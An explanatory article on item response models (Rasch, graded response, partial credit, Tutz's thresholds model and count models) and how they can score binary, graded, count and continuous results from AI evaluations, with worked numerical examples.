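# Ordinal, count and continuous item response models for scoring AI evaluations, and when their item difficulties fail

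## Item response models and the kinds of score AI evaluations produce

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that explain respondents' scores on test items using one number for each respondent's ability and one or more numbers for each item, chiefly its difficulty. Psychologists and educational testers developed most of the theory for school examinations and attitude questionnaires, and researchers now fit the same models to AI systems. In AI evaluations, the respondent is an AI system together with its prompt, tools and budget, and an item is a single scored task, question or rubric criterion.

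In *Item Response Thresholds Models*, Tutz (2022) describes three features that item response models share. They place items on the same scale as the trait the test measures, they use that trait to explain why scores on different items are correlated, and they treat scores as random, giving probabilities for them.

Most AI leaderboards just report an average. The table below uses made-up data to show how an average can mislead. Items 1 to 3 are easy and items 4 to 6 are hard. A 1 is a pass, a 0 is a fail, and a dash marks an item the respondent never took.

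| Respondent | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | 75% |
| B | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% |

A has the best average only because it did not take items 5 and 6. Of the four items A took, A passed three and C passed all four. B and C had the same result on every item they both took.

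Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, used simulations to measure how much averaging scores can distort a ranking. In one of four scenarios, Kang gave eight simulated security products true abilities and six types of attack true difficulties, then left a third of the product–attack pairs untested. A weak product faced only easy attacks, and the best product faced mostly hard ones. The ranking by averages had a correlation of 0.809 with the true ranking (1 would be the same order), and one product rose from third place to first. An item response model recovered the true order. In another scenario, where every respondent took every item, averages also recovered the true order. Kang generated the scores from the same model that later recovered the ranking, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether real AI scores follow that model.

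### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The simplest of these models is the Rasch model, for items that a respondent either passes or fails. Write θ for ability and δ for difficulty. The probability of a pass is

P(Y = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. If a respondent has ability 1.5 and an item has difficulty 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. An item's difficulty is defined as the ability at which a respondent has a probability of one half.

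*On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* (2019) explains the formula by supposing that on each attempt a respondent performs at its ability plus some random noise, and passes when the sum exceeds the item's difficulty. The chance of a pass is then F(θ − δ), where F, called the response function, is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the noise. Logistic noise gives the Rasch model and normal noise gives the older normal-ogive model. The choice between such curves usually depends on computational convenience, according to *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis* (2020).

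Suppose the easy items in the table have difficulty −2 and the hard ones +2. Under the Rasch model, a respondent's best-fitting ability is the one at which the expected number of passes equals the observed number. This gives 0.63 for A, 1.36 for B and 1.44 for C. B now ranks above A because the model accounts for which items each of them faced.

The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) adds a discrimination α for each item, which sets how sharply the chance of a pass rises with ability:

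P(Y = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(θ − δ)).

With α = 2 the probability of 0.73 in the example becomes 0.88, and with α = 0.5 it falls to 0.62. An item with low discrimination hardly separates strong respondents from weak ones, sometimes because the item is faulty. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that many low-discrimination items in common language-model benchmarks had wrong answer labels. Some researchers add a third parameter, a minimum probability of a correct answer, to account for lucky guesses. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) does this for multilingual benchmarks.

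Discrimination also matters when the table has no gaps. In the 2PL, a pass counts towards the ability estimate in proportion to the item's discrimination, whereas an average weights all items equally. *Estimating Racial and Ethnic Healthcare Quality Disparities Using Exploratory Item Response Theory* (2023), a paper on hospital care, states that an unweighted average is a suitable measure of the underlying trait only when all items have equal discrimination.

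Abilities and difficulties have no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to all of them leaves every probability unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the discriminations. Whoever fits the model therefore has to set the scale, for instance by making the mean ability of a reference group zero. A difficulty of 0.5 cannot be interpreted without knowing how the scale was set, which matters when comparing difficulties from two separate fits. "Ability" also has a narrower meaning in these models than in ordinary use. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) defines it as performance within a specified benchmark and evaluation protocol, and warns against reading it as general intelligence.

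### Assumptions, calibration and information

Using a single θ per respondent means assuming that one trait drives the scores, which is often doubtful for a mixed collection of tasks. Hofmann and colleagues got better results from a separate single-trait model for each of six benchmarks than from one model across all six or from models with several traits.

The models also assume local independence, meaning that once ability is known, a respondent's score on one item gives no further information about its score on another. The probability of a respondent's whole row of scores is then the product of the probabilities of the individual scores. A language model that starts each question afresh can still violate this assumption because, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out, memory between items is not the issue. Two coding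 tasks that need the same obscure library are dependent even if the model is reset between them, because a respondent that knows the library is more likely to pass both. An item response model that ignores this dependence counts the same evidence twice and overstates the precision of its estimates.

Rubrics are an obvious place to look for violations of local independence, because several criteria grade the same answer. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) tests for violations by taking each pair of criteria and correlating the parts of their verdicts that the model doesn't explain. In a small sample, some correlation would appear by chance even if local independence held, so the test runs the same analysis on simulated data that satisfy it exactly. It flags a real pair only when its correlation is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

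Calibration is the estimation of item difficulties and discriminations from the scores of a set of respondents. The difficulty is that nobody knows the respondents' abilities either. One could solve for everything at once, but then each new respondent brings a new unknown, and with few items the item estimates stay biased however many respondents one adds. Marginal maximum likelihood, the standard remedy in psychometrics, treats the respondents as draws from a distribution of ability, often a normal one. For each respondent it takes the probability of the whole row of scores at every possible ability, averages over the distribution, and multiplies the results across respondents:

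L(α, δ) = ∏ᵢ ∫ ∏ⱼ P(yᵢⱼ | θ, αⱼ, δⱼ) g(θ) dθ,

where i runs over respondents, j over items, and g is the density of ability. The estimates are the values of α and δ that make L largest.

In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over a grid of ability values. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* uses 61 points between −4 and 4. The program starts with rough item parameters and calculates how probable it is that each respondent's ability lies at each grid point. It then refits the items using those probabilities as weights, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Finally, it estimates the abilities with the item parameters held fixed.

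Much of the AI work uses other estimation methods. Hofmann and colleagues fitted a Bayesian version of the 2PL to 102 language models by sampling, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* estimates abilities and item parameters jointly, with priors to keep the estimates stable. Kang calls the criterion in the simulation "marginal", but its formula is joint and includes priors. Every method needs enough distinct respondents. Takayama and Shimizu note that querying the same language model many times reduces the noise in its scores but does not add a respondent.

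How much a score tells about ability depends on where the item sits. For a binary item in the 2PL the item information is

I(θ) = α² P(1 − P),

which is largest, at α²/4, when ability equals difficulty. In the Rasch model, where α = 1, that maximum is 0.25. Two units away from the difficulty the information has dropped to about 0.10, and four units away to under 0.02. Given local independence, information adds up over items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. For respondent A in the table the total is 0.35, which makes the standard error about 1.7. The gap between A and B was 0.73. So the model corrected the order, but four items each are far too few to be confident in it. Adaptive testing, which chooses each next item from the respondent's earlier scores, exists largely to spend items where information is high.

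### The scores that AI evaluations return

The formulas so far require pass/fail scores, which many current evaluations produce. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models capture-the-flag tasks, which a model passes if it breaks into a system and retrieves a hidden string. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks.

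Other evaluations return a proportion. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) has 282 real questions from pancreatic cancer patients and their families, with 3,130 rubric criteria written largely by oncology fellows. A language model judges whether each criterion is met, and the score for a question is the points earned, minus penalties for misleading content, divided by the maximum possible. The averages of 22 models ranged from 46.5% to 82.3%. The score cannot exceed 100%, but an answer that earns no points and incurs a penalty falls below zero, so the range of such a score should be checked before one chooses an item response model for it. For multiple-choice tests, where a system exposes its probabilities, Takayama and Shimizu use the probability it assigns to the correct option, a number between 0 and 1, instead of marking the answer right or wrong.

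Counts are common in tests of AI agents. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Pass-or-fail scoring would give Opus 4.6 the same score as a model that could not get past the first step. Treating the steps as 32 binary items would be no better, because later steps build on earlier ones, which badly violates local independence. A single count per attempt records partial progress without treating the steps as independent items.

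The number of successes in repeated attempts is another kind of count, in which each attempt is a fresh run at the same item. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, by December 2026, both Astra models had succeeded in every completed run on a much harder network, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded in none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's count as 12 out of 12. Such an item separates the new models from the old one but provides almost no information about which of the new ones is stronger. Maximum likelihood cannot give a finite ability estimate from a perfect record alone,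 because a higher θ always fits slightly better.

Evaluators often discard some of the information in a count when they report it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports one result as 20 of 22 challenges solved "at least once". A system that succeeds on one try in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries, so its score under this rule would look much like that of a system that succeeds every time.

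### What disappears when grades become pass or fail

Evaluations also reduce ordered grades to right or wrong. In *SleuthBench*, a benchmark for AI data analysts, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) planted known patterns in public data tables. They asked six models to find the patterns, first with Python alone and then with Python plus a set of precomputed statistics they call the Empirical Layer. A pipeline of automatic checks and a language-model judge graded each answer correct, partial or incorrect. The headline accuracy counts only correct answers, so a partial answer scores the same as an incorrect one.

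Accuracy on questions about faults in the data rose only from 83.8% to 84.0% when the models got the extra statistics, but the full grades showed a different pattern.

| 456 answers on data quality | Correct | Partial | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python alone | 382 | 24 | 50 |
| Python plus Empirical Layer | 383 | 12 | 61 |

The number of partial answers halved, and the number of incorrect answers rose by eleven. The share of answers that were at least partly right fell from 89.0% to 86.6%. If partial answers earn half a point, the average score falls from 86.4% to 85.3%, even though accuracy rose slightly. The shift involves only about a dozen answers and may be noise, but a reader who sees only the accuracy can't detect it.

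Scoring a partial grade as half a point is also arbitrary. In *SleuthBench*, a partial grade can mean one correct column out of two, or the right column with a value outside the tolerance, while a lone number outside the tolerance is graded incorrect. Some items therefore offer a middle grade and others in effect do not, and where there is one, it may not lie halfway between failure and success. The same problem arises with questionnaires. *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan* (2019) first collapses the answers "yes", "perhaps" and "no" into two categories, then fits an ordinal model that uses all three and estimates the thresholds between them from the data.

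Psychometrics has long had separate models for each kind of score. Tutz lists the graded response and partial credit models for ordered grades, Rasch's Poisson model for counts, and several more for continuous scores. An evaluation that mixes pass-or-fail tasks, graded answers, rubric percentages and attack steps would need several of these models and a way to link their scales. Tutz instead proposes a single equation for the chance of scoring above any given value. Can one such model use all the kinds of score that AI evaluations produce? And do its item difficulties stay fixed when the respondents are few and closely related, when somebody has picked the items for a purpose, or when a system has found a way to game the score?

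## One equation for binary, ordinal, count and continuous scores

*SMART* (2025) simulates students to predict how hard exam questions are. It uses one item response model for ordered grades that give partial credit and a quite different one for continuous scores between 0 and 1. Tutz's thresholds model covers both cases with one equation.

The equation comes from the pass/fail model, P(Y = 1) = F(α(θ − δ)). When the only scores are 0 and 1, passing is the same as scoring above 0, so the left side could equally be P(Y > 0). Now suppose a judge grades answers from 0 to 4, and pick a pass mark, say anything above 2. Every answer either clears that mark or does not, so the binary model can describe the chance of clearing it. Write δ(2) for the difficulty of scoring above 2. A different pass mark gives a different difficulty. Tutz assumes that the binary model holds for every pass mark at once,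 with the same F, the same ability for the respondent and the same discrimination for the item:

P(Y > y) = F(α(θ − δ(y))).

Only the difficulty δ(y) changes with y, and it never decreases as y increases. An answer that scores above 3 also scores above 2, so P(Y > 3) is at most P(Y > 2), and because F is increasing, δ(3) is at least δ(2). If F is symmetric around zero, as the logistic and normal curves are, then F(0) = ½, and δ(y) is the ability at which a respondent has an even chance of scoring above y.

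An item with several grades has a separate difficulty for each score threshold. Suppose item A has difficulties −1, 0, 1 and 2 for scoring above 0, 1, 2 and 3, and item B has 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. Avoiding a zero is harder on B, but getting the top grade is harder on A. One number per item can rank the items at every threshold only if their difficulty functions never cross. The gap between two such numbers holds at every threshold only if the functions are also parallel, differing by a constant. Tutz tested for parallel functions using 200 Germans' answers to five questions about political fears, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Using logarithmic difficulty functions, he found that the items needed different slopes (a likelihood ratio statistic of 39.66 on 4 degrees of freedom, far more than chance would explain). A reported difficulty for a graded item should therefore include the threshold.

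In psychometrics, "threshold" usually means a point on the latent scale, the unobserved scale of ability. *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* derives the model for ordered grades from fixed cut points that divide the range of performance (ability plus noise) into grades. A respondent gets a 2 when its performance falls between the second and third cut points. In Tutz's model, the threshold y is instead a value on the observed scale, such as "more than 2 points" or "more than 70% of the rubric", so anyone can check whether an answer passed it without fitting a model. The difficulty function then converts y to a position on the ability scale.

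The two descriptions agree. Tutz and Jordan (2022), in *Latent Trait Item Response Models for Continuous Responses*, prove that for a continuous score with a strictly increasing difficulty function, δ(Y) has the same distribution as θ − ε/α, where ε is noise with distribution F. If F is symmetric, the minus sign makes no difference, and the transformed score is ability plus noise. Starting from the observed scale lets y be any number, so the equation does not need a fixed list of grades.

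### From exceeding a threshold to getting a grade

The probability of one particular grade is the difference between two probabilities of exceeding a threshold:

P(Y = r) = P(Y > r − 1) − P(Y > r).

The first term is 1 for the lowest grade. The second term is 0 for the highest grade, because no answer can score above the maximum, and the difficulty function is infinite there.

For item A, with logistic F and α = 1, consider a respondent with ability 0.5. The differences between ability and difficulty are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, so the chances of exceeding 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.818, 0.622, 0.378 and 0.182. The chance of a grade 0 is 1 − 0.818 = 0.182, the chance of a grade 2 is 0.622 − 0.378 = 0.245 (using unrounded values), and so on. The table also includes a respondent with ability 1.5.

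| Ability | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.195 | 0.182 |
| 1.5 | 0.076 | 0.107 | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.378 |

The expected grade is the sum of the chances of exceeding each of the four thresholds. It is 2.00 at ability 0.5, 2.74 at 1.5 and 3.33 at 2.5, so the first one-unit increase in ability adds 0.74 of a grade and the second adds 0.59. A leaderboard of average grades would show progress slowing here, even though ability rose by the same amount each time.

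The pattern is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of passing a threshold to the chance of failing it. When ability rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the log-odds for the four thresholds go from 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 to 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so each rises by exactly 1. The assumption that all thresholds shift by the same amount is called the parallel shift assumption, and real scores can easily violate it. For example, a new version of an AI system might stop producing worthless answers without producing excellent ones more often.

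All thresholds of an item should share one discrimination α, because giving each threshold its own leads to impossible probabilities. Suppose P(Y > 0) = F(θ) and P(Y > 1) = F(2(θ − 0.5)). At ability 2 these are 0.88 and 0.95, so the respondent would be more likely to score above 1 than above 0. A single α per item prevents this because the curves for its thresholds never cross.

With a continuous score, any exact value has probability zero, so the model needs a density instead. The chance of scoring y or less is 1 − F(α(θ − δ(y))). Differentiating with respect to y gives

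f_Y(y) = f(α(θ − δ(y))) · α · δ′(y),

where f is the derivative of F. The first factor is largest where the difficulty equals the respondent's ability. The last factor is the slope of the difficulty function. Where δ is steep, a narrow band of scores covers a wide band of abilities, so many respondents end up with scores in that band.

For example, let δ(y) = 2y − 1, with logistic F, α = 1 and ability 0.5. At y = 0.75 the difficulty is also 0.5, so the density is f(0) times the slope of δ, or 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the chance of a score between 0.745 and 0.755 is about 0.005. A straight-line difficulty function does not limit the score's range, so percentages and counts need curved functions.

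The likelihood uses differences for discrete scores and densities for continuous ones. If a scale has enough grades, the choice between them may hardly affect the estimated abilities. Tutz and Jordan analysed answers to the five fear questions first as seven categories and then as a continuous score, and the two sets of trait estimates correlated at 0.995. There is no reason to expect such close agreement with three grades.

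### The models inside the class

If the score is 0 or 1, the equation uses only one value of the difficulty function, δ(0), and reduces to the binary model. This is the two-parameter logistic model if F is logistic, and the Rasch model if α is also fixed at 1.

With more than two grades, and no restriction on δ except that it increases, the equation is the graded response model, which the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima introduced in 1969. Textbooks usually write it with "at least" instead of "above". Since scoring above r − 1 means scoring at least r, one can set δ_r = δ(r − 1) and get

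P(Y ≥ r) = F(α(θ − δ_r)), for r = 1, …, k.

In *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models*, Tutz (2020) describes the graded response model as a set of binary models that hold simultaneously, one for each way of splitting the grades into a low group and a high group. On a scale from 0 to 4, a grade of 2 means pass, pass, fail, fail on the four splits. The pattern fail, pass, fail, fail cannot occur, because any score above 1 is also above 0.

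An evaluator therefore cannot recode a graded item as four independent pass/fail items. In the example, multiplying the four probabilities at ability 0.5 as if the splits were independent would assign 36% of the total probability to patterns that cannot occur.

### Why the partial credit model lies outside it

The other standard model for ordered grades is the partial credit model, which Geoff Masters proposed in 1982. It compares neighbouring grades. Among answers that received either r − 1 or r, the chance of the higher grade follows a Rasch model:

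P(Y = r | Y is r − 1 or r) = F(θ − δ_r), with logistic F.

The odds of grade r against grade r − 1 are thus e^(θ − δ_r). Multiplying these odds together, starting from grade 0, gives the probability of each grade:

P(Y = r) = e^(rθ − (δ_1 + … + δ_r)) / C(θ),

where C(θ) is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. The next table uses the same four numbers, −1, 0, 1 and 2, in both models, again at ability 0.5.

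| Model | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded response | 0.182 | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.195 | 0.182 |
| Partial credit | 0.054 | 0.244 | 0.403 | 0.244 | 0.054 |

*On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* connects the two rows, building on a derivation by the psychometrician David Andrich. If we take four independent Rasch items, one per threshold, and keep only the results where no pass comes after a fail, the number of passes follows the partial credit model exactly. In the example, the pattern pass, pass, fail, fail has probability 0.259 before we discard any results, and the five patterns we keep have a total probability of 0.643. Dividing 0.259 by 0.643 gives the 0.403 in the table.

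The partial credit model is not a thresholds model because it breaks the parallel shift. If ability rises from 0.5 to 1.5 in the example, the log-odds of scoring above 0 rise by 2.50 and those of scoring above 3 rise by 1.79, so no single α fits both. Choosing another F does not help, because in any thresholds model the two curves are shifted copies of each other, and here they have different shapes. An extra unit of ability adds about 1 to the log-odds of scoring above 0 when ability is very low and about 4 when it is very high. For scoring above 3, it adds about 4 when ability is very low and about 1 when it is very high.

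Difficulties from the two models are therefore not comparable. In the graded response model, a top threshold of 2 means that a respondent with ability 2 has a 50% chance of the top grade. In the partial credit model, it means that the top two grades are equally likely at ability 2, and in the example the chance of the top grade is 41%. The partial credit difficulties also don't have to increase from grade to grade. Andrich regards a reversed order as an anomaly in the data, while *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* argues that the order is not part of the model.

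Verhelst and Verstralen argue that Masters's original reading of the partial credit model's δ's, as difficulties of successive steps in solving a problem, is unjustified. The model for successive steps is the sequential model, in which F(θ − δ_r) is the chance that a respondent who has reached level r − 1 also reaches level r. It looks like the more natural choice for an AI agent that must finish one stage of an attack before it can start the next. With logistic F, it too lies outside the thresholds class, because the chance of reaching level 2 is the product of two logistic curves. Verhelst and Verstralen also show that the partial credit model suits sums of binary responses that are not independent, such as a rubric total built from several yes/no criteria for the same answer.

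The partial credit model has one property that the graded response model lacks. Under local independence, the probabilities of a respondent's scores on different items multiply, so the exponents add up. The result has the form

e^(θ × total score) × (a factor without θ) / (C_1(θ) · C_2(θ) · …).

The individual scores affect the estimate of θ only through their total, which is called a sufficient statistic for ability. Two respondents with the same total on the same items get the same estimate, however they earned their points.

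Suppose two respondents each take two items like the one in the example. The first respondent gets grades 3 and 2, and the second gets 4 and 1. The partial credit model gives both an ability of 1.05, while the graded response model gives 1.00 to the first and 1.24 to the second.

Which behaviour is better depends on how people will use the scores. Zwitser and Maris, in *Ordering Individuals with Sum Scores*, argue that, for the sake of accountability, an examiner who judges people by a sum score should reach the same conclusions as from the full pattern of answers, and that a sufficient sum score ensures this. The same argument applies to a leaderboard that publishes only totals. Ark and Bergsma (2010), in *A note on stochastic ordering of the latent trait*, point out that most well-known models for graded scores do not guarantee that respondents with higher totals tend to have higher ability,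 although a broad class of them guarantees a weaker form of this ordering.

If the items differ in discrimination, the sufficient statistic is a weighted total rather than the plain one. According to Tutz's taxonomy, sufficiency also requires the logistic F, but it matters less when one estimates the item parameters by marginal maximum likelihood, which does not rely on it.

### Cutting a score into categories

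Merging grades or cutting a continuous score into ordered categories does not change the form of the thresholds model. Tutz proves that a continuous score follows this model if and only if the graded response model holds for every such cut.

One half of the proof divides the scores into categories at any cut points τ_1 < τ_2 < … < τ_k, so that a score is in category r if it is above τ_r but not above τ_(r+1). A score is then in category r or higher exactly when it is above τ_r, and the thresholds model gives this a probability of F(α(θ − δ(τ_r))). With δ_r = δ(τ_r), this is the graded response model, with the same ability and discrimination as the thresholds model.

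For the other half, suppose the graded response model holds for every set of cuts, and the respondents' abilities don't depend on the cuts. Cutting only at a score y leaves two categories, so the model gives P(Y > y) = F(α(θ − d)) for some number d. We define δ(y) as that number for every score y.

We still need to show that α is the same at every score and that δ never decreases. Cutting the scale at both y and a higher score y′ gives an item with three categories and, like any graded response item, a single discrimination. Its probabilities of exceeding y and y′ must equal those from the separate cuts, because the events are the same, so the discrimination at y equals the discrimination at y′. The thresholds of a graded response item are also in order, so δ(y) is at most δ(y′). The thresholds model follows from these two results.

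Suppose one lab publishes rubric percentages and another reports only whether its system scored above 70%. If the thresholds model holds for the percentages, the second lab's result is a response to a binary item with difficulty δ(0.7) on the same ability scale.

The partial credit model does not allow this. Merging grades 3 and 4 in the example makes the log-odds of the merged grade against grade 2 rise by 1.27 between abilities 0.5 and 1.5, but the model requires a rise of 1. Jansen and Roskam (1986) proved in *Latent Trait Models and Dichotomization of Graded Responses* that the Rasch model for several categories, unlike Samejima's logistic model, no longer holds after categories are merged. They took this as a reason to doubt the use of the Rasch model for graded scores.

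Defenders of the Rasch model draw the opposite conclusion. *Rasch sensitivity and Thurstone insensitivity to graded responses* treats sensitivity to merging categories as a virtue. If four categories work well, merging them loses precision, and the loss shows up as worse fit in the Rasch model but not in a model that is insensitive to merging. That is a fair point about designing a grading scale. But many cuts in AI evaluations are chosen when reporting results, and a model that tolerates different cuts is more useful for comparing those results.

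Reducing grades to pass or fail loses information, even when the model allows it. For graded items, the item information is the sum over grades of the squared slope of each grade's probability, divided by that probability. In the example, the five grades give 0.319 at ability 0.5, and a pass mark of "above 1" gives 0.235. At ability 2.5, the five grades give 0.250 but the pass mark gives only 0.070, because nearly every answer from a respondent that strong passes. At that ability, an evaluation that reports only pass or fail would need between three and four such items to match one graded item.

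### Fixing the scale and saving parameters

Like the binary models, the thresholds model requires the analyst to set the zero and the unit of the ability scale. Tutz shows that, once F is chosen, fixing one discrimination and one ability is enough, for instance α = 1 for item 1 and θ = 0 for respondent 1.

To see why, suppose we know all the true probabilities. Respondent 1's probabilities on item 1 are F(−δ(y)), so inverting F gives that item's difficulty function at every y. The other respondents' probabilities on item 1 then give their abilities. On any other item, two respondents with different abilities give two equations for each y, which are enough to solve for α and δ(y). If every respondent had the same ability, we could not recover the discriminations.

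Instead of fixing an ability, one can fix a value of item 1's difficulty function, such as δ(0) = 0. The value at the top grade does not work because it is infinite for every item. As a third option, Tutz and Jordan set the mean of the ability distribution to zero and the first item's discrimination to 1, then estimate the spread of abilities from the data. This suits marginal maximum likelihood.

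Those conditions guarantee a unique answer only when the probabilities are known. With few respondents, some thresholds will have little data to estimate them from. If no respondent scored above 3 on an item, the best-fitting value of δ(3) is infinite.

A graded response item with grades 0 to 4 has four free difficulties and a discrimination. One with grades 0 to 10 has ten difficulties and a discrimination, so fifty such items have 550 parameters. Tutz reduces the number by giving the difficulty function a fixed shape:

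δ(y) = δ_0 + δ_1 · g(y),

where g is a known increasing function, δ_0 moves the whole function up or down, and δ_1 stretches it. Each item then has three parameters, however many grades it has, and the fifty items have 150.

With g(y) = y the thresholds are equally spaced, as in item A, where δ_0 = −1 and δ_1 = 1. With g(y) = log(1 + y) the gaps shrink towards the top of the scale. A logarithmic function that also starts at −1 and ends at 2 has thresholds at −1, 0.50, 1.38 and 2. At ability 0.5 the five grades have probabilities 0.182, 0.318, 0.206, 0.111 and 0.182, so the choice of g shifts a good deal of probability between the middle grades.

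Whether items share a shape seems to depend on the questionnaire. *Beyond Shared Thresholds* (2026) estimated separate thresholds for each item in three attitude surveys. In the survey on confidence in political institutions, the items differed in location and spread, but their thresholds had very similar relative spacing. A common g with separate δ_0 and δ_1 for each item would describe that pattern well. Elsewhere, some items had middle thresholds close together and wide gaps towards the extremes, while others were more evenly spaced.

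*Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan* tried a stricter model on its questionnaire with three possible answers per item. The items shared one set of thresholds, which each item could shift up or down without changing the spacing between them. Cross-validation favoured this simpler model over one with separate thresholds for each item by 4.7 points, but the standard error was 14.1, so the comparison does not show which model predicts better.

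A shared shape can also be the wrong one. On the questions about political fears, Tutz and Jordan compared several choices of g with equal numbers of parameters. They treated the answers as seven categories and used normal F. The log-likelihood was −2,065 with a logarithmic function, −1,825 with a straight line and −1,802 with a curve that steepens towards both ends of the scale, which fitted best of the three. Tutz also used flexible curves, whose shape is determined by the data. Even after a penalty for their extra parameters, these fitted much better than the logarithm (an AIC of 3,484 against 3,981, where lower is better). The poor choice of shape visibly changed the difficulty functions, but the two sets of trait estimates had a correlation of 0.959, so most of the ordering of the respondents was preserved.

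## Difficulty functions for counts and continuous scores

An item graded from 0 to 4 has four thresholds, and a model can estimate a separate difficulty for each. This is impossible for counts with no maximum and for scores that can take any value between 0 and 1. The modeler then has to restrict the shape of the difficulty function, and this choice largely replaces the choice of a distribution in older models for such scores.

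### Rasch's Poisson model and its extension

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch proposed the best known of those older models in 1960. A respondent's count on an item has a Poisson distribution with mean

μ = e^(θ − δ),

so each extra unit of ability multiplies the expected count by e, or about 2.7. The Poisson distribution describes how many events happen in a fixed period if they occur independently and at a constant rate. Its variance always equals its mean.

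Beisemann (2022), in *A flexible approach to modelling over-, under- and equidispersed count data*, objects that the Poisson model uses one number for both the mean and the variance of the counts, so an item's difficulty also fixes how precisely it measures a given respondent. If the mean is 7, the standard deviation has to be 2.6. Real counts often vary more than this (overdispersion) or less (underdispersion), and some tests contain items of both kinds. Overdispersion makes the reported standard errors too small. For a respondent that takes four items with an expected count of 7 on each, the Poisson model gives a standard error of 0.19 for ability, but if the true variance is four times the mean, the standard error is really about 0.38. Tutz (2024), in *A General Framework for Random Effects Models for Binary, Ordinal, Count Type*, makes the same objection to Poisson regression models with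 random effects.

The Conway–Maxwell–Poisson distribution adds a parameter ν for the spread. *A Conway-Maxwell-Multinomial Distribution for Flexible Modeling of Clustered Categorical Data* (2019) gives its formula as

P(Y = y) = λ^y / ((y!)^ν · Z),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a count y is λ/y^ν times the probability of y − 1, so a larger ν makes high counts die out faster. At ν = 1 the distribution is Poisson. Values below 1 give overdispersion and values above 1 give underdispersion.

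For a long time this distribution was awkward to use because λ equals the mean only when ν = 1. Huang (2016), in *Mean-parametrized Conway-Maxwell-Poisson regression models for dispersed counts*, solved this by specifying the mean and computing the λ that produces it. An item response model can then keep Rasch's formula for the mean and estimate ν separately. The first such model appeared in 2020, and Beisemann added a discrimination parameter for each item.

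The extra parameter can improve the fit considerably. In *Introducing a Computerized Figural Memory Test Based on Automatic Item Generation*, the counts were underdispersed, and adding a single ν shared by all items gave a likelihood ratio statistic of 34.18 on one degree of freedom. The paper notes that the Poisson model may still be a useful approximation for estimating abilities and difficulties, even when its variance is wrong.

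### A logarithmic difficulty function

Tutz proposes the thresholds model with

δ(y) = δ_0 + δ_1 · log(1 + y)

for counts. The 1 is there because a count can be zero, and log 0 is not finite.

If F is normal, α = 1, δ_0 = −2 and δ_1 = 1, the difficulty of scoring above 6 is −2 + log 7 = −0.05, and the difficulty of scoring above 7 is −2 + log 8 = 0.08. A respondent with ability 0 has a 52% chance of scoring above 6 and a 47% chance of scoring above 7, so the median count at ability 0 is 7. At ability 1 the median is 20. The table compares this item with a Poisson item with a mean of 7 at ability 0. Each cell gives the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile.

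| Model | Ability 0 | Ability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 5, 7, 9 | 16, 19, 22 |
| Thresholds, α = 1 | 3, 7, 14 | 10, 20, 39 |
| Thresholds, α = 3 | 5, 7, 9 | 16, 20, 25 |

Raising α from 1 to 3 narrows the distribution without moving the median. With α = 3, the quartiles match those of the Poisson model at ability 0 but not at ability 1. This is because the spread grows roughly in proportion to the count in the logarithmic model, but only with the square root of the count in the Poisson model.

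A larger slope δ_1 makes counts respond less to ability, because one unit of ability multiplies the median plus 1 (before rounding) by e^(1/δ_1). It also makes counts vary less for a respondent of fixed ability. Tutz considers the model with a separate slope for each item about as flexible as the Conway–Maxwell–Poisson model.

The Poisson model is a partial credit model without a top grade, because the odds of a count of y against y − 1 are e^(θ − δ)/y. It breaks the parallel shift for the same reason the partial credit model does, so it is not a special case of the thresholds model. The choice between the Poisson and thresholds models has to be based on data.

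Tutz compared them on a verbal fluency test. Each of 202 people had one minute per task to name animals, things sold in a supermarket, words beginning with f and words beginning with s.

| Model | AIC (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Rasch's Poisson model | 4,154.58 |
| Thresholds model, logarithmic, a slope for each task | 4,094.11 |
| Thresholds model, splines | 4,039.59 |

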